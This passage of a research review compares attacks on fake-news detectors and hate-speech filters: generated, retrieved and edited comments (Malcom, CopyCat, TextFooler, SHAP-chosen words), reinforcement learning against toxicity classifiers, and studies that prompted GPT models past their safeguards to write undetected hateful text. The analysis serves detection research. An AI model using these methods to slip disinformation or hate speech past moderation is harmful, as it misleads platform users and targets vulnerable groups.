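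Reinforcement learning helped most against the BAD classifier, which was part of the reward. The share of toxic replies that BAD missed rose from 64.3% to 90.2%, while the share that Davinci003 missed rose only from 58.3% to 62.9%. Perspective had already missed 97.0% before this step, so there was little room for improvement. The gains might have been larger with better labels. In an early test, GPT-3.5-turbo had recognised only 68.8% of its own implicitly toxic replies. Nearly 30% of the replies it sorted as harmless were implicitly toxic, so the reward model learned from many wrong comparisons.

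These success rates probably overstate how well the same replies would do now, because the classifiers are old and today's models are far more capable. Of the five classifiers, Davinci003 did best in 2023. It was a general language model that classified text by following an instruction, much like the policy-based models that OpenAI released two years later. It missed only 9% of a sample of ToxiGen's toxic statements, while Perspective missed 72%. It also recognised examples that had fooled all five classifiers once Wen and colleagues added their own analysis of such texts to its prompt.

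More recent work gives the generator more than a number to learn from. *RADAR* (2026) trains a fake-news detector against a model that writes fake news, and turns the detector's judgement into written comments on what gave the article away. A score of 0.91 shows only that a text failed, whereas a written criticism can identify the part that needs changing. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) has a model explain why a hateful, toxic or fake text would be recognised as such, then write an instruction for rewording that particular text. This is editing, since it starts from an existing text. In one of its examples, the rewording just removes a swear word and leaves a comment with nothing to moderate. Wen and colleagues found the same failure when they rewarded only the classifier's score.

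### Telling the model which words to use

An attacker who can't fine-tune a model can still use what a classifier reacts to by putting it in the prompt. For comment injection, Ahmed and Spezzano find the words that push a fake-news detector towards "fake" or "real", then ask a language model to use those words in a believable comment on the article.

They use SHAP, a method that assigns each word its share of a verdict, to find the words. The deletion test in editing attacks can fail when two words have the same effect. Suppose a detector scores an article at 0.30 with no comment, at 0.60 if the comment contains either "rumour" or "hoax", and at 0.62 if it contains both. Deleting either word from a comment that contains both lowers the score by only 0.02, so both words appear unimportant under the deletion test.

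SHAP considers every order in which the words could be added and averages the change each word makes. If "rumour" comes first, it adds 0.30, and if it comes second, it adds 0.02. Its credit is the average, 0.16, and "hoax" gets the same. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.32. For a text with a set *N* of *n* words, the credit of word *i* is

*φ*<sub>i</sub> = ∑<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

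where *v*(*S*) is the detector's score when only the words in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*. A 20-word text has more than a million such sets, so in practice programs estimate the credits from a sample of them. That still takes many queries, but the attacker can reuse the influential words in comments on other articles.

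For the accurate story about the library's Sunday opening, the attacker might give the model the words "rumour" and "confirmed", and the model might write "Is the Sunday opening confirmed or is it just a rumour?" The comment is on topic, nobody has posted it before, and, unlike most universal triggers, it reads as an ordinary sentence.

A word's SHAP value measures its effect in a particular text, and that effect may change in a new comment. "It's not a rumour, the council has confirmed it" contains the same two words but means the opposite. A detector that responds mainly to single words could treat both comments similarly, while one that takes meaning into account would not. The method therefore seems best suited to detectors that rely heavily on vocabulary.

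Ahmed and Spezzano tested the comments on dEFEND, TextCNN and RoBERTa and report higher success rates than earlier comment attacks.

### Three kinds of misleading comment

Tong and colleagues use no information from the detector at all. They wrote one set of instructions, fixed it before generating the comments, and didn't choose between versions by how well they worked. The instructions ask for one of three kinds of comment, which the researchers based on work in psychology. Under the library story, they might look like this:

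- **Fact distortion** adds a false detail: "I rang them and it's only one Sunday in June."
- **Logical confusion** draws a conclusion that doesn't follow: "They shut early at Christmas, so they can't possibly be opening on Sundays."
- **Emotional manipulation** appeals to fear or distrust: "They're hiding something from the staff, don't fall for it."

Real users make similar arguments. Tong and colleagues cite a South Korean petition that gained signatures quickly, which some people took as proof that outsiders were manipulating it.

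Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-32B wrote the comments. Two annotators checked a sample of 540 and accepted 90.6% as relevant, natural and true to the intended kind. Getting a natural tone can take some effort. For *XDAC*, Go, Kim and colleagues built a collection of machine-written Korean news comments to train detectors. They used several models and added informal language, emojis and expressions of emotion.

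Tong and colleagues then measured how fake-news detectors performed with the original comments and with the attack comments. The Weibo16 and Weibo20 datasets contain Chinese posts, and RumourEval-19 is in English. The table gives F1 before and after the attack, averaging the score for fake articles and the score for real ones. Dual-CAN and GenFEND are newer detectors that use comments, and GenFEND also adds comments written by a language model to the evidence. CogniDir is Tong and colleagues' own detector, tested here before any training on attack comments. Qwen2.5-32B is a general language model that classifies the article from its text and comments without special training.

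| Detector | Weibo16 | Weibo20 | RumourEval-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 0.902 → 0.727 | 0.884 → 0.557 | 0.648 → 0.407 |
| Dual-CAN | 0.895 → 0.366 | 0.872 → 0.436 | 0.628 → 0.377 |
| GenFEND | 0.915 → 0.578 | 0.892 → 0.640 | 0.662 → 0.456 |
| CogniDir | 0.955 → 0.792 | 0.936 → 0.728 | 0.822 → 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.831 → 0.282 | 0.823 → 0.367 | 0.553 → 0.343 |

Every detector lost a lot of accuracy, even though the comments had not been optimized against any of them. The losses varied between datasets. dEFEND held up better than GenFEND on Weibo16 but worse on Weibo20. The RumourEval-19 figures are the least certain because that test set has only 55 articles, 16 of them fake.

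The fall for Qwen2.5-32B on Weibo16 is the most striking, but it needs careful interpretation. The test set has 70 fake and 112 real articles, so a detector that labelled every article fake would score 0.278. Qwen scored 0.282, so it may have labelled almost every article fake when misleading comments appeared below it, although other patterns of error could give the same score.

The result also depends on the language models' temperature. The main experiments used 0.2, which leaves a little randomness in the answers. At 0, where the model always picks the likeliest word, Qwen fell from 0.805 to 0.495, a drop of 0.310 compared with 0.549 at 0.2. Across all four language models, the average difference between the two settings was only 0.004 on Weibo16. Tong and colleagues therefore consider their conclusions stable, but the average is small because large rises and falls cancel out. The attack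 clearly hurts Qwen at either setting, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

On Weibo16, the attack made GenFEND accept 47.9% of the fake articles it had previously recognised and reject 36.4% of the real ones. Attackers could therefore use such comments either to protect a false story or to discredit a true one.

The comparison has two weaknesses. In the tests of a single kind of comment, every comment under the article is an attack comment, but an ordinary attacker can't delete the genuine ones. The tests also compare attack comments only with the original ones. Model-written comments that weren't designed to mislead might also have caused detection errors, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the misleading content.

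In Tong and colleagues' tests of CogniDir, fact distortion succeeded 20.6% of the time, logical confusion 24.1% and emotional manipulation 28.3%, averaged over the three datasets and different numbers of comments. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) covers only emotional tone, and describes sentiment-based attacks written by language models as previously unexplored in fake-news detection.

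The attack's average success rate rose from 14.5% with no malicious comments to 28.7% with three. But the rate with no comments should be zero, because Tong and colleagues count only verdicts that were correct before the attack. The reported rates may include articles that the detector misclassified from the start. If so, the three comments account for only about 14 of the 28.7 percentage points.

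### Hate speech written by language models

Shen and colleagues' study of hate speech detectors is the closest equivalent for filter evasion. After removing the refusals, they had 7,838 texts about 34 groups, of which three annotators judged 3,641 hateful. They ran eight detectors on the texts, including Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation service and TweetHate, a classifier trained on 13 sets of tweets.

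The detectors caught most of the hateful texts. Moderation missed 10%, Perspective 13% and TweetHate 19%. All eight detectors scored higher overall on the machine-written texts than on a collection of human-written posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Perspective's F1, for example, was 0.821 on the machine-written texts and 0.679 on the human-written posts. An attacker therefore gains no obvious advantage by having a language model, rather than a person, simply write hate speech.

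Shen and colleagues warn, however, that detectors get worse with newer models. Perspective's F1 was 0.878 on texts by GPT-3.5 and 0.621 on texts by GPT-4, which they read as a sign that detectors can't identify hate speech from more capable models. But their figures indicate that the decline came from false alarms. Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 81.5% to 46.3%. Combined with the F1 scores and the number of texts of each kind, this means that Perspective caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and about 98% of GPT-4's.

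The cause was probably swearing. More than half of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and many were compliments with a swear word added for emphasis. The instructions that Shen and colleagues used to bypass the models' safeguards asked for profanity, so GPT-4 may simply have followed them more closely. Flagging these harmless texts is a problem for a platform that doesn't want to delete enthusiastic comments, but it doesn't help anyone get hate speech past a filter.

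#### Asking for text that detectors will miss

Shen and colleagues also directly told GPT-3.5 to write harmful text that hate speech detectors wouldn't catch. The sample was small, apparently 22 hateful texts judging by the published percentages. Perspective missed eight of these, Moderation two and TweetHate one. Wen and colleagues had used the same family of models and found that Perspective and Moderation missed about 97% of toxic replies.

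Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Wen and colleagues asked for text that only implies its toxic meaning, while Shen and colleagues specified only the goal and left the method to the model. The definitions of harm also differed. Shen and colleagues counted only text that attacks people for who they are. Wen and colleagues also counted replies that agreed with a toxic message, which made up 22% of GPT-3.5-turbo's toxic replies. A classifier may miss such a reply if it gives too little weight to the message before it.

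#### Editing what the model wrote

An attacker can also have a language model write the text, then edit it until the detector no longer flags it. Shen and colleagues tried five editing attacks on 120 generated hateful texts that Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate had all caught. TextFooler, the most successful, replaces important words with others of similar meaning that fit the sentence. It got 96.6% to 97.5% of the texts past each detector.

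The annotators then checked a sample of the edited texts to see whether they were still hateful towards the same group. The table gives the results for Perspective. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share still hateful, assuming the sample is typical of the successful texts.

| Edit | Success rate | Queries per text | Still hateful | Successful and still hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
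| TextBugger | 84.9% | 194 | 84.6% | 72% |
| TextFooler | 96.6% | 329 | 73.3% | 71% |
| TextFooler, names of groups unchanged | 85.2% | not reported | 95.4% | 81% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 82.4% | 19 | 34.8% | 29% |

TextFooler often replaced the name of the targeted group, because detectors react strongly to such names, and the text then no longer attacked anyone in particular. When Shen and colleagues stopped it from replacing those names, its success rate fell by 11 points, but more of its output remained hateful, and successful hateful outputs increased overall.

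Paraphrasing took far fewer queries, but nearly two thirds of the checked texts lost their hateful meaning. The paraphraser was BLOOMZ-3B, a small model from 2022. A better model might preserve more of the hateful meaning, although the models that Przybyła and colleagues used also softened offensive wording.

Shen and colleagues also trained a surrogate model on Perspective's outputs for several thousand texts and ran TextFooler against the surrogate, to avoid sending Perspective hundreds of queries per text. TextFooler fooled the surrogate 99.2% of the time, and 47.1% of the texts then got past Perspective on the first attempt.

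## Does generation succeed more often than retrieval or editing?

A retrieval attacker can post only comments that already exist, and an editing attacker stays close to one starting text. A language model can write any comment, including those the other two methods could produce, so the best comment it could generate for an article must be at least as effective as the best retrieved or edited one.

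But a generator won't necessarily find that comment. Malcom writes a comment for a new article based on what it learned from other articles, without testing the comment on the detector. A retrieval attacker who holds the detector could test a hundred old comments on the new article and post the best. So whether generation succeeds more often in practice depends on how hard each attacker searches, which varies a lot across published comparisons.

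Le and colleagues found that Malcom beat randomly retrieved comments by a wide margin. Koren and colleagues found that retrieval matched or beat Malcom in nearly all cases when the attacker selected comments by their influence. Together, these results suggest that using the detector to choose the words matters more than whether the words are new.

### Malcom against CopyCat and three editing attacks

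Le and colleagues' white-box test used a recurrent network that correctly labelled 70% of GossipCop articles and 71% of PHEME articles. The attacker wanted the detector to label the target articles, which had no comments yet, as real. The table gives the success rates, averaged over three runs, and how far each is above the row the paper labels "baseline".

| Attack | GossipCop | Points above baseline | PHEME | Points above baseline |
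|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Baseline" | 41.6% | 0 | 53.3% | 0 |
| CopyCat | 49.7% | 8.1 | 78.4% | 25.1 |
| TextBugger | 74.9% | 33.3 | 97.5% | 44.2 |
| HotFlip | 80.3% | 38.7 | 95.8% | 42.5 |
| Universal trigger | 92.9% | 51.3 | 95.1% | 41.8 |
| Malcom | 98.1% | 56.5 | 96.6% | 43.3 |
| Malcom without its style losses | 98.6% | 57.0 | 100.0% | 46.7 |

Malcom clearly beat CopyCat on both datasets. Its lead over editing is clear only on GossipCop, and even there the universal trigger came within about five points. On PHEME, Malcom and the three editing attacks were effectively tied. TextBugger scored 0.9 points higher than Malcom, a difference of about two articles, since the tenth of the dataset used for testing would include about 198 fake articles.

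The version of Malcom without the realism and relevance losses did best on both datasets, as one would expect from a generator that only has to fool the detector. The full system wrote better comments but scored 0.5 points lower on GossipCop and 3.4 points lower on PHEME.

Malcom also made real articles look fake about 92% of the time on GossipCop and 95% on PHEME. Le and colleagues don't report how often the other attacks did this, so the comparison covers only attempts to make articles look real.

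PETGEN's tests on account classifiers are the other direct comparison of all three methods. There too, generation clearly led on only one of the two datasets, and the retrieval baseline chose randomly among similar texts.

### What does the "baseline" row measure?

Le and colleagues don't define the row or list it among the attacks they compared. Le reprints the figures in a 2022 doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, but doesn't explain the row there either. The definition matters because a baseline of 41.6% would mean that much of CopyCat's 49.7% needed no attack.

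The row seems to give the share of articles that the detector labels real when nobody attacks it. But under the paper's definition, an attack can succeed only on articles that the detector would otherwise have classified correctly, so doing nothing should succeed 0% of the time. The row might instead show the effect of adding an ordinary comment that was not chosen to fool the detector.

Le and colleagues also tested Malcom without its attack loss, which leaves a generator that writes comments without having learned anything about the detector. Its success rate on GossipCop was 43.4%, or 39.2% when they removed the style losses as well. On PHEME, the generator without either kind of loss reached 51.9%. All three figures are within 2.4 points of the baseline, so whatever the baseline row measures, comments written with no knowledge of the detector get about the same result.

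That experiment also separates the effect of writing a new comment from the effect of training against the detector, which the comparison of Malcom with CopyCat combines. Generation without the attack loss did worse than retrieval, by 6.3 points on GossipCop and 26.5 on PHEME (the PHEME figure is for the version without style losses). Adding the attack loss raised Malcom's success rate on GossipCop from 43.4% to 98.1%. Writing new comments therefore contributed little or nothing by itself, and nearly all of Malcom's advantage came from training against the detector.

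Subtracting the baseline changes the ratios between the attacks' results more than their ranking. On GossipCop, Malcom's raw success rate is about twice CopyCat's, but its gain over the baseline is seven times as large. On PHEME, Malcom's gain is only 1.7 times CopyCat's. If the baseline is what it appears to be, generation is not "twice as effective" as retrieval on either dataset.

### Did the attackers have the same access?

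In principle, every attacker in the white-box test could see the detector's parameters, but CopyCat did not use them because it picks comments at random. HotFlip, TextBugger and the universal trigger used the detector to choose their changes, and Malcom used it throughout training. The test therefore compares a retrieval attack that used no information from the detector with three editing attacks and a generator that used it extensively.

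The editing attacks also had limits. Le and colleagues describe HotFlip and TextBugger as replacing one word per comment, whereas the original TextBugger could make further changes if the first one failed. All three editing attacks each started from only one retrieved comment, but an attacker with white-box access could start from several and keep the best result.

Malcom was also restricted, because it chose among its drafts by relevance alone. Testing the drafts on the detector could only have raised its success rate, although that rate was already 98.1% on GossipCop.

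### CopyCat's weakest result

CopyCat's 49.7% success rate on GossipCop is unusually low for that attack. Le and colleagues also tested it on five other detectors, where it succeeded between 67.0% and 80.2% of the time. The other attacks used a surrogate detector in these black-box tests, but CopyCat never uses a detector, so its five results test retrieval as directly as the first.

One of the five detectors was another recurrent network of the same design as the white-box network. CopyCat succeeded against it 68.9% of the time, 19 points more than against the white-box network. The baseline's success rate was also higher, at 50.9% instead of 41.6%, but that accounts for only about half of the difference. CopyCat beat the baseline by 15.0 to 22.6 points across the five detectors, compared with 8.1 points in the white-box test.

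Retrieval did worst on the detector used for the headline white-box comparison. Malcom still had higher success rates than CopyCat on the other five detectors, but the 48-point gap in the white-box test is a poor guide to how far random retrieval usually falls behind. On PHEME, CopyCat's white-box result of 78.4% was much closer to its results on the other detectors.

### More than one malicious comment

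A popular article may already have many genuine comments, which can dilute the effect of a malicious one. Le and colleagues tested this on GossipCop with up to 20 existing comments, using what they call the attack ratio:

attack ratio = malicious comments added / existing comments.

A ratio of 40% means adding four malicious comments to ten existing ones, so 4/14, or 29%, of all the comments are malicious. A ratio of 100% means adding ten, so half are malicious.

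Malcom kept its success rate at 80% or more with only 40% as many malicious comments as genuine ones. The universal trigger, the next best attack in this test, needed 100%. On an article with 20 genuine comments, Malcom would need 8 malicious comments and the universal trigger would need 20. The two attacks were only about five points apart on articles with no comments, so Malcom's advantage over editing appears to be larger when there are genuine comments to outweigh.

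In the white-box test, Le and colleagues also found that adding more than one malicious comment made little difference to any attack. This seems inconsistent with the trigger needing a ratio of 100%, but the attack's success rate might rise slowly and cross 80% only at the highest ratio.

The number of comments mattered more when Le and colleagues attacked detectors through a surrogate. When the ratio of malicious to existing comments was above 40%, Malcom did better as the number of existing comments grew, while the other attacks improved little even with more malicious comments. Malcom's improvement may simply come from more attempts, because at a fixed ratio, an article with more existing comments also receives more malicious ones. At 60%, for example, an article with 5 existing comments gets 3 malicious ones, and an article with 20 gets 12.

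The position of an extra comment can also matter. Le and colleagues put the malicious comments last, and recurrent networks often retain more about the latest items, so these comments may have had more influence than they would have had earlier in the sequence.

A late comment can also have no influence. Le and colleagues report their detectors' accuracy using the first ten comments under each article. A platform that always judged articles this way would ignore the eleventh comment, however persuasive it was, so an attacker would have to post early. Retrieving an existing comment allows earlier posting than waiting for a suitable new one to copy, but a trained generator can also write its comment as soon as the article appears.

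Tong and colleagues used a harsher mixture to measure their detector's weaknesses during training. They kept three original comments under each article and replaced the rest with attack comments. Their work adds evidence that the number of comments matters, but it doesn't show that generation benefits from this more than other methods do, because they didn't compare generated comments with retrieved or edited ones.

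### Does selected retrieval catch up with Malcom?

Koren and colleagues removed retrieval's main disadvantage by using the detector's scores to choose the comment. They compared their two selection rules with CopyCat and Malcom, adding one comment to each article in both directions. Their 2024 abstract ranks the attacks but doesn't give their success rates, so "matched or beat" could mean anything from a tie to a large lead.

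The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the result.

| | Le and colleagues | Koren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of retrieved comment | Random, from a similar article | By influence, then by topic or generality |
| Detectors attacked directly | One recurrent network | dEFEND, TextCNN and RoBERTa |
| Datasets | GossipCop and PHEME | GossipCop and PolitiFact |
| Direction compared | Fake to real | Both |
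| Existing comments | None in the main test | Tests with and without them |

The choice of comment is probably the most important difference. An attack that selects from many comments can do far better than one that takes the first it finds, even if both draw on the same pool. A rough calculation for GossipCop gives an idea of the effect. Let *b* be the share of articles that the detector would label real anyway, *q* the chance that one random comment changes one of the remaining verdicts, and *h* the number of comments the attacker tests. If the comments' effects are independent, the attacker succeeds with probability

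*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>h</sup>).

With a baseline of 41.6% and CopyCat's success rate of 49.7%, *q* is about 14%. Testing 5 comments would raise the success rate to about 72%, testing 10 to 87%, and testing 20 to 97%, close to Malcom's 98.1%. GossipCop articles average 24 comments, so one similar article could supply enough candidates. The true figures would be lower because some articles' predictions are hard to change with any comment, but even a much smaller effect would remove most of the gap between CopyCat and Malcom.

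Koren and colleagues' procedure may include some of this effect. They select *h* candidates for each attack, partly to avoid the variation from picking a single comment at random and partly to raise the chance of success. They don't explain in the abstract how they choose which candidate to post. If they test every candidate on the target article and count a success when any of them works, their attack gets *h* attempts. Malcom would need the same number of attempts for a fair comparison.

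Selecting comments by topic might help even without influence scores. *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors*, the project's earlier abstract, describes choosing comments that are close in topic to the articles and doesn't mention an influence threshold. In preliminary tests on dEFEND, this method beat the team's version of CopyCat in most cases. The team's stated aim at the time was to match Malcom, so the later result looks like an improvement on the first method.

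#### How strong was the Malcom that retrieval beat?

If Malcom had again succeeded 98% of the time, no other attack could have beaten it by more than two points. So wherever Koren and colleagues found an attack that beat Malcom, either the lead was very small or Malcom did worse than in Le and colleagues' white-box test.

Malcom might have done worse against RoBERTa, whose vocabulary of words and word pieces differs from that of Malcom's generator. Because of this difference, Malcom's gradient method can't be applied directly, and an attacker would have to adapt the generator or train it on another detector. PolitiFact may also favour retrieval, because a small dataset gives a generator less text to learn from. Le and colleagues left PolitiFact out because it was much smaller and covered fewer topics.

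Malcom's results also depend on how well it is trained. The instructions Le and colleagues publish with their code include a comment generated in a run they stopped early. The comment is almost entirely the word "goodness", repeated up to the maximum length. They note that results improve once training converges. Another team that trained Malcom too briefly, or with unsuitable settings, could therefore get a much weaker attack from the same code.

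That comment nevertheless changed the detector's verdict on an accurate article from real to fake. High success rates against a detector that reacts this way to a meaningless comment partly measure the detector's fragility, so they are weak evidence of which attack is more persuasive.

Koren and colleagues' tests included stronger detectors, dEFEND and RoBERTa, which were both more than 80% accurate, compared with 70% for the recurrent network in Le and colleagues' GossipCop test. Selected retrieval matched or beat Malcom in nearly all the cases tested, so its success didn't depend only on TextCNN, which was 69% accurate and easier to fool. Without the rates for each detector, it isn't possible to tell where its lead was largest.

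### Language models that know which words matter

Ahmed and Spezzano also use generation, but they give a pretrained language model the words that most affect the detector. In their 2026 abstract, they call the method "competitive" with earlier generative and retrieval attacks and also report "higher attack success rates". Both descriptions can be true if the method was ahead in some tests and level in others, or ahead by a small margin throughout.

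The abstract gives one overall conclusion for dEFEND, TextCNN and RoBERTa, with no rates by detector or direction, so it is difficult to judge whether the advantage holds beyond TextCNN. For example, a new attack that gained 15 points over the best earlier one on TextCNN but lost 3 points on each of the other two detectors would average 3 points higher, despite being weaker on both of the more accurate detectors.

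If the lead holds on each detector, it would support the idea that access to the detector matters more than the source of the text. It would also suggest that scores for individual words are more useful than the influence method's single score per comment. But some of the lead may come from better writing, since a language model from 2026 writes much better than Malcom did in 2020. Running the same language model without the word scores would show how much they contribute.

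### Are these detectors a fair test for newer systems?

All the comparisons so far use detectors that are small by current standards, some of which were barely better than guessing. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers, found that large language models were often easier to fool than smaller models. Attacks on Gemma, a language model from Google, were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT.

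The benchmark covers fact-checking, propaganda, rumours and hyperpartisan news. It shows that newer detectors are also vulnerable, but its attacks modify the text under judgement, so it doesn't rank retrieval, editing and generation. Tong and colleagues found that misleading comments badly reduced Qwen's accuracy, which also suggests that newer detectors are vulnerable but doesn't rank the three methods. A general language model might be less sensitive to single words than a small detector and more easily misled by a plausible argument. If so, generated comments could work better than retrieved ones against newer detectors, but none of these studies tests that.

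### Success rates in filter evasion

These comparisons come from comment injection or, in PETGEN's case, from classifiers that judge whole accounts. They don't show which method is best for filter evasion, where the text also has to keep its harmful meaning.

Requiring that the text also be harmful can reverse which attack succeeds more often. Wen and colleagues found that a generator trained only against the classifier tends to write harmless text. An editing attack at least starts with the message that the attacker wants to post. Success rates from studies of editing and generation can't show which works more often because the studies use different texts, classifiers and definitions of harm.

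A separate chapter of Le's thesis describes an attack on classifiers for cyberbullying, toxic comments and hate speech that replaces words with alternative spellings collected from real users' posts. This method edits the original sentence using retrieved spellings instead of generating a new one with Malcom.

A direct comparison would give all three attackers the same messages, the same classifier and the same number of queries. People would then check which of the texts that got past the classifier still conveyed the original message. The retrieval attacker's archive would also have to predate the messages, or the test could count copies of the comments the attacker was supposed to replace as successes.

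## Fluency and diversity, and what each costs

Le and colleagues also scored how well each attack's comments were written. On GossipCop, comments from Malcom, a small network that learned from real people's comments, scored 0.759. CopyCat, which posts real people's comments, scored 0.650. Le and colleagues attribute Malcom's higher score not to better writing but to the measure, which gives a lower score to comments with a more varied vocabulary.

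An attacker wants each comment to look normal and, when posting a thousand, wants them not to look like copies of each other. A score for one of these qualities can improve while the other quality gets worse.

### How BLEU penalises an unusual comment

The quality measure was BLEU, which researchers first developed to compare machine translations with human ones. Let *p*<sub>n</sub> be the share of a comment's *n*-word sequences that also occur in a set of reference texts. BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares,

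BLEU = *b* (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>1/N</sup>,

where *b* is 1 unless the comment is shorter than the references, in which case it is smaller. A sentence to be translated has a few good translations to serve as references. A comment has no correct version, so Le and colleagues used human comments that they had kept out of the training data.

Suppose there are four references, all on the library's Sunday opening:

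- "this is great news for the town"
- "i think this is a good idea"
- "about time they opened on sundays"
- "i can not wait to go"

A generator writes "i think this is great news". All six words and all five word pairs occur in the references, so its BLEU score for sequences of up to two words is 1, the maximum. A person writes "finally somewhere warm to read on sundays". Only the words "to", "on" and "sundays" and the pair "on sundays" occur in the references, so the score is (3/7 × 1/6)<sup>1/2</sup>, or 0.27. With thousands of references, more of the person's comment would match, but "somewhere warm to read" would still be rare.

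*Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) lists this as one of two flaws in BLEU. The other is that BLEU doesn't account for repetition. If the generator posted "i think this is great news" under every article in GossipCop, its average score would still be 1.

BLEU is a little more informative for attacks that edit a comment, because it then compares versions of the same comment. HotFlip lowered the score of CopyCat's comments from 0.650 to 0.618, and the universal trigger lowered it to 0.545. TextBugger's comments scored 0.643, although it breaks words apart in ways any reader would notice. More successful attacks can also lose more of the original meaning. When Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues compared six small language models as sources of synonyms, the one with the best attack score preserved less meaning than average, and the one that preserved the most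 had the lowest attack score.

### Perplexity and topic coherency

For a comment of *T* words, perplexity (lower for more predictable text) is

exp(−(1/*T*) ∑<sub>t</sub> log *p*(*c*<sub>t</sub> | *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>t−1</sub>)).

The word probabilities used earlier for "Has anyone confirmed this" (0.02, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.4) give a perplexity of 12.6. This means the model's average uncertainty per word was the same as for a choice among 12.6 equally likely words.

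Researchers often treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency, and perplexity does help identify garbled text. But people write less predictably than language models. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found lower perplexity in comments it classed as written with a model's help than in those it classed as human. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the study sorted the comments with a detector that may itself react to predictable wording. Still, minimising perplexity would probably make an attacker's comments less like human ones.

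Le and colleagues measured relevance with a topic model, comparing the mix of topics in each comment with the mix in the article. On GossipCop, CopyCat's comments scored 0.585 and Malcom's scored 0.730. The universal trigger scored 0.725 by adding phrases such as "edit season edit" to CopyCat's comments. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish relevant comments from comments that merely contain a few relevant words.

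Both high scores also partly reflect how the attacks were designed, since the trigger attack and Malcom each used a topic model to choose their words or drafts, and CopyCat didn't.

Asking people avoids some of these problems. Go and colleagues had four people rate 140 machine-written and 70 human-written comments on Korean news articles. The raters judged 94.8% of the machine-written comments relevant and 71.3% grammatical and natural, compared with 87.1% and 44.6% of the human-written ones. So people, like BLEU, can rate generated comments above real ones. Because so many human commenters write carelessly, correct grammar isn't evidence of a human author.

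### Measuring variety

Le and colleagues measured diversity by the generator's negative log-likelihood, or NLL-gen. As Nie and colleagues define it,

NLL-gen = −E<sub>r</sub>[log *p*(*r*)],

where *r* is a real comment and *p*(*r*) is the probability that the generator would write exactly that comment. Lower values are supposed to mean more diversity. A generator that writes many kinds of comment has to reserve some probability for each of them, while one that always writes the same few gives every other comment almost none.

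This calculation doesn't use any generated text, so it can misjudge how diverse a generator's output is. A generator that picked every word at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 would hardly ever repeat a comment, but it would give each word of a real comment a probability of 1 in 10,000, for an NLL-gen of 9.2 per word. By this measure, it would be far less diverse than Malcom. A high NLL-gen can mean either that the generator repeats itself or that it writes gibberish.

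Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019), in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*, also point out that a generator can give a high probability to many bad sentences as well as to real ones. They add that the calculation, like teacher forcing, ignores how the generator continues its own text.

Self-BLEU, which Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed as a test for repetitive generators, works on the texts themselves. It takes each text in a collection, uses all the others as references, and averages the BLEU scores:

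self-BLEU = (1/*m*) ∑<sub>i</sub> BLEU(*c*<sub>i</sub>, all the other comments),

where *m* is the number of comments. A high score means that the comments share many phrases. If they are all identical, it is 1.

Self-BLEU doesn't measure quality, so random words score as very diverse. The score also depends on the number of texts, since a larger collection contains more possible matches, and computation time grows with the square of that number. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) mentions reports that self-BLEU fails to detect some repetitive generators.

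The official program also had a fault. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) reports that the program took texts and references from the same collection only on its first run. When the researchers corrected this, every model scored 1, probably because each text was now among its own references. Published scores from that program may therefore not be comparable.

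### What Malcom's style and attack modules cost

Malcom's style module contains the realism and relevance losses, and its attack module contains the attack loss. Le and colleagues trained versions of the generator with and without each module. The table gives the results on GossipCop. Higher is better for BLEU, coherency and success, and lower is better for NLL-gen.

| Version | BLEU | NLL-gen | Coherency | Attack success |
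|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither module | 0.645 | 1.664 | 0.727 | 39.2% |
| Style only | 0.741 | 2.032 | 0.769 | 43.4% |
| Attack only | 0.740 | 2.639 | 0.659 | 98.6% |
| Both (Malcom) | 0.759 | 2.520 | 0.730 | 98.1% |

Adding the style module to the attack-only version of Malcom raised coherency from 0.659 to 0.730 and lowered attack success by half a point, or about one article in the test set. The drop was larger against some detectors that Malcom hadn't trained on. BLEU rose only slightly, from 0.740 to 0.759. Coherency was 0.727 with neither module, so the style module mostly restored the relevance that the attack module had removed.

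Adding the attack module to the plain generator raised BLEU from 0.645 to 0.740, as much as adding the style module did, although the attack loss does not measure writing quality. NLL-gen also rose, from 1.664 to 2.639. The most likely explanation is that the generator narrowed its output to common phrases, which match the references easily. A generator trained with only the attack module eventually repeats a few words. The attack-only version in the table may not have reached that point, but its BLEU score does not reveal this risk.

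Adding the attack module to a model that already had the style module worsened NLL-gen from 2.032 to 2.520. If these figures are averages per word, as their size suggests, a typical ten-word real comment became about 130 times less probable under the model.

The increase in NLL-gen after the attack module was added could mean that the comments became less varied, less like what people write, or both. NLL-gen measures the same thing as the likelihood loss from Malcom's first stage of training, so almost any later training for another purpose will worsen it. The style module alone raised it from 1.664 to 2.032.

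### Why a trained generator starts to repeat itself

Mode collapse is a failure in which a generator repeats a few outputs. Minimising the attack loss can lead to it even when training works correctly. Suppose two comments raise the library article's fake-news score from 0.30 to 0.56 and 0.55. Both change the verdict, and their losses are 0.580 and 0.598. A generator that alternates between them has an average loss of 0.589, while one that always writes the first has a loss of 0.580, so training moves the generator towards repeating the first comment.

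The same holds for any number of comments. If *p*(*c*) is the probability of writing comment *c* and *ℓ*(*c*) is its loss, the average loss is

∑<sub>c</sub> *p*(*c*) *ℓ*(*c*),

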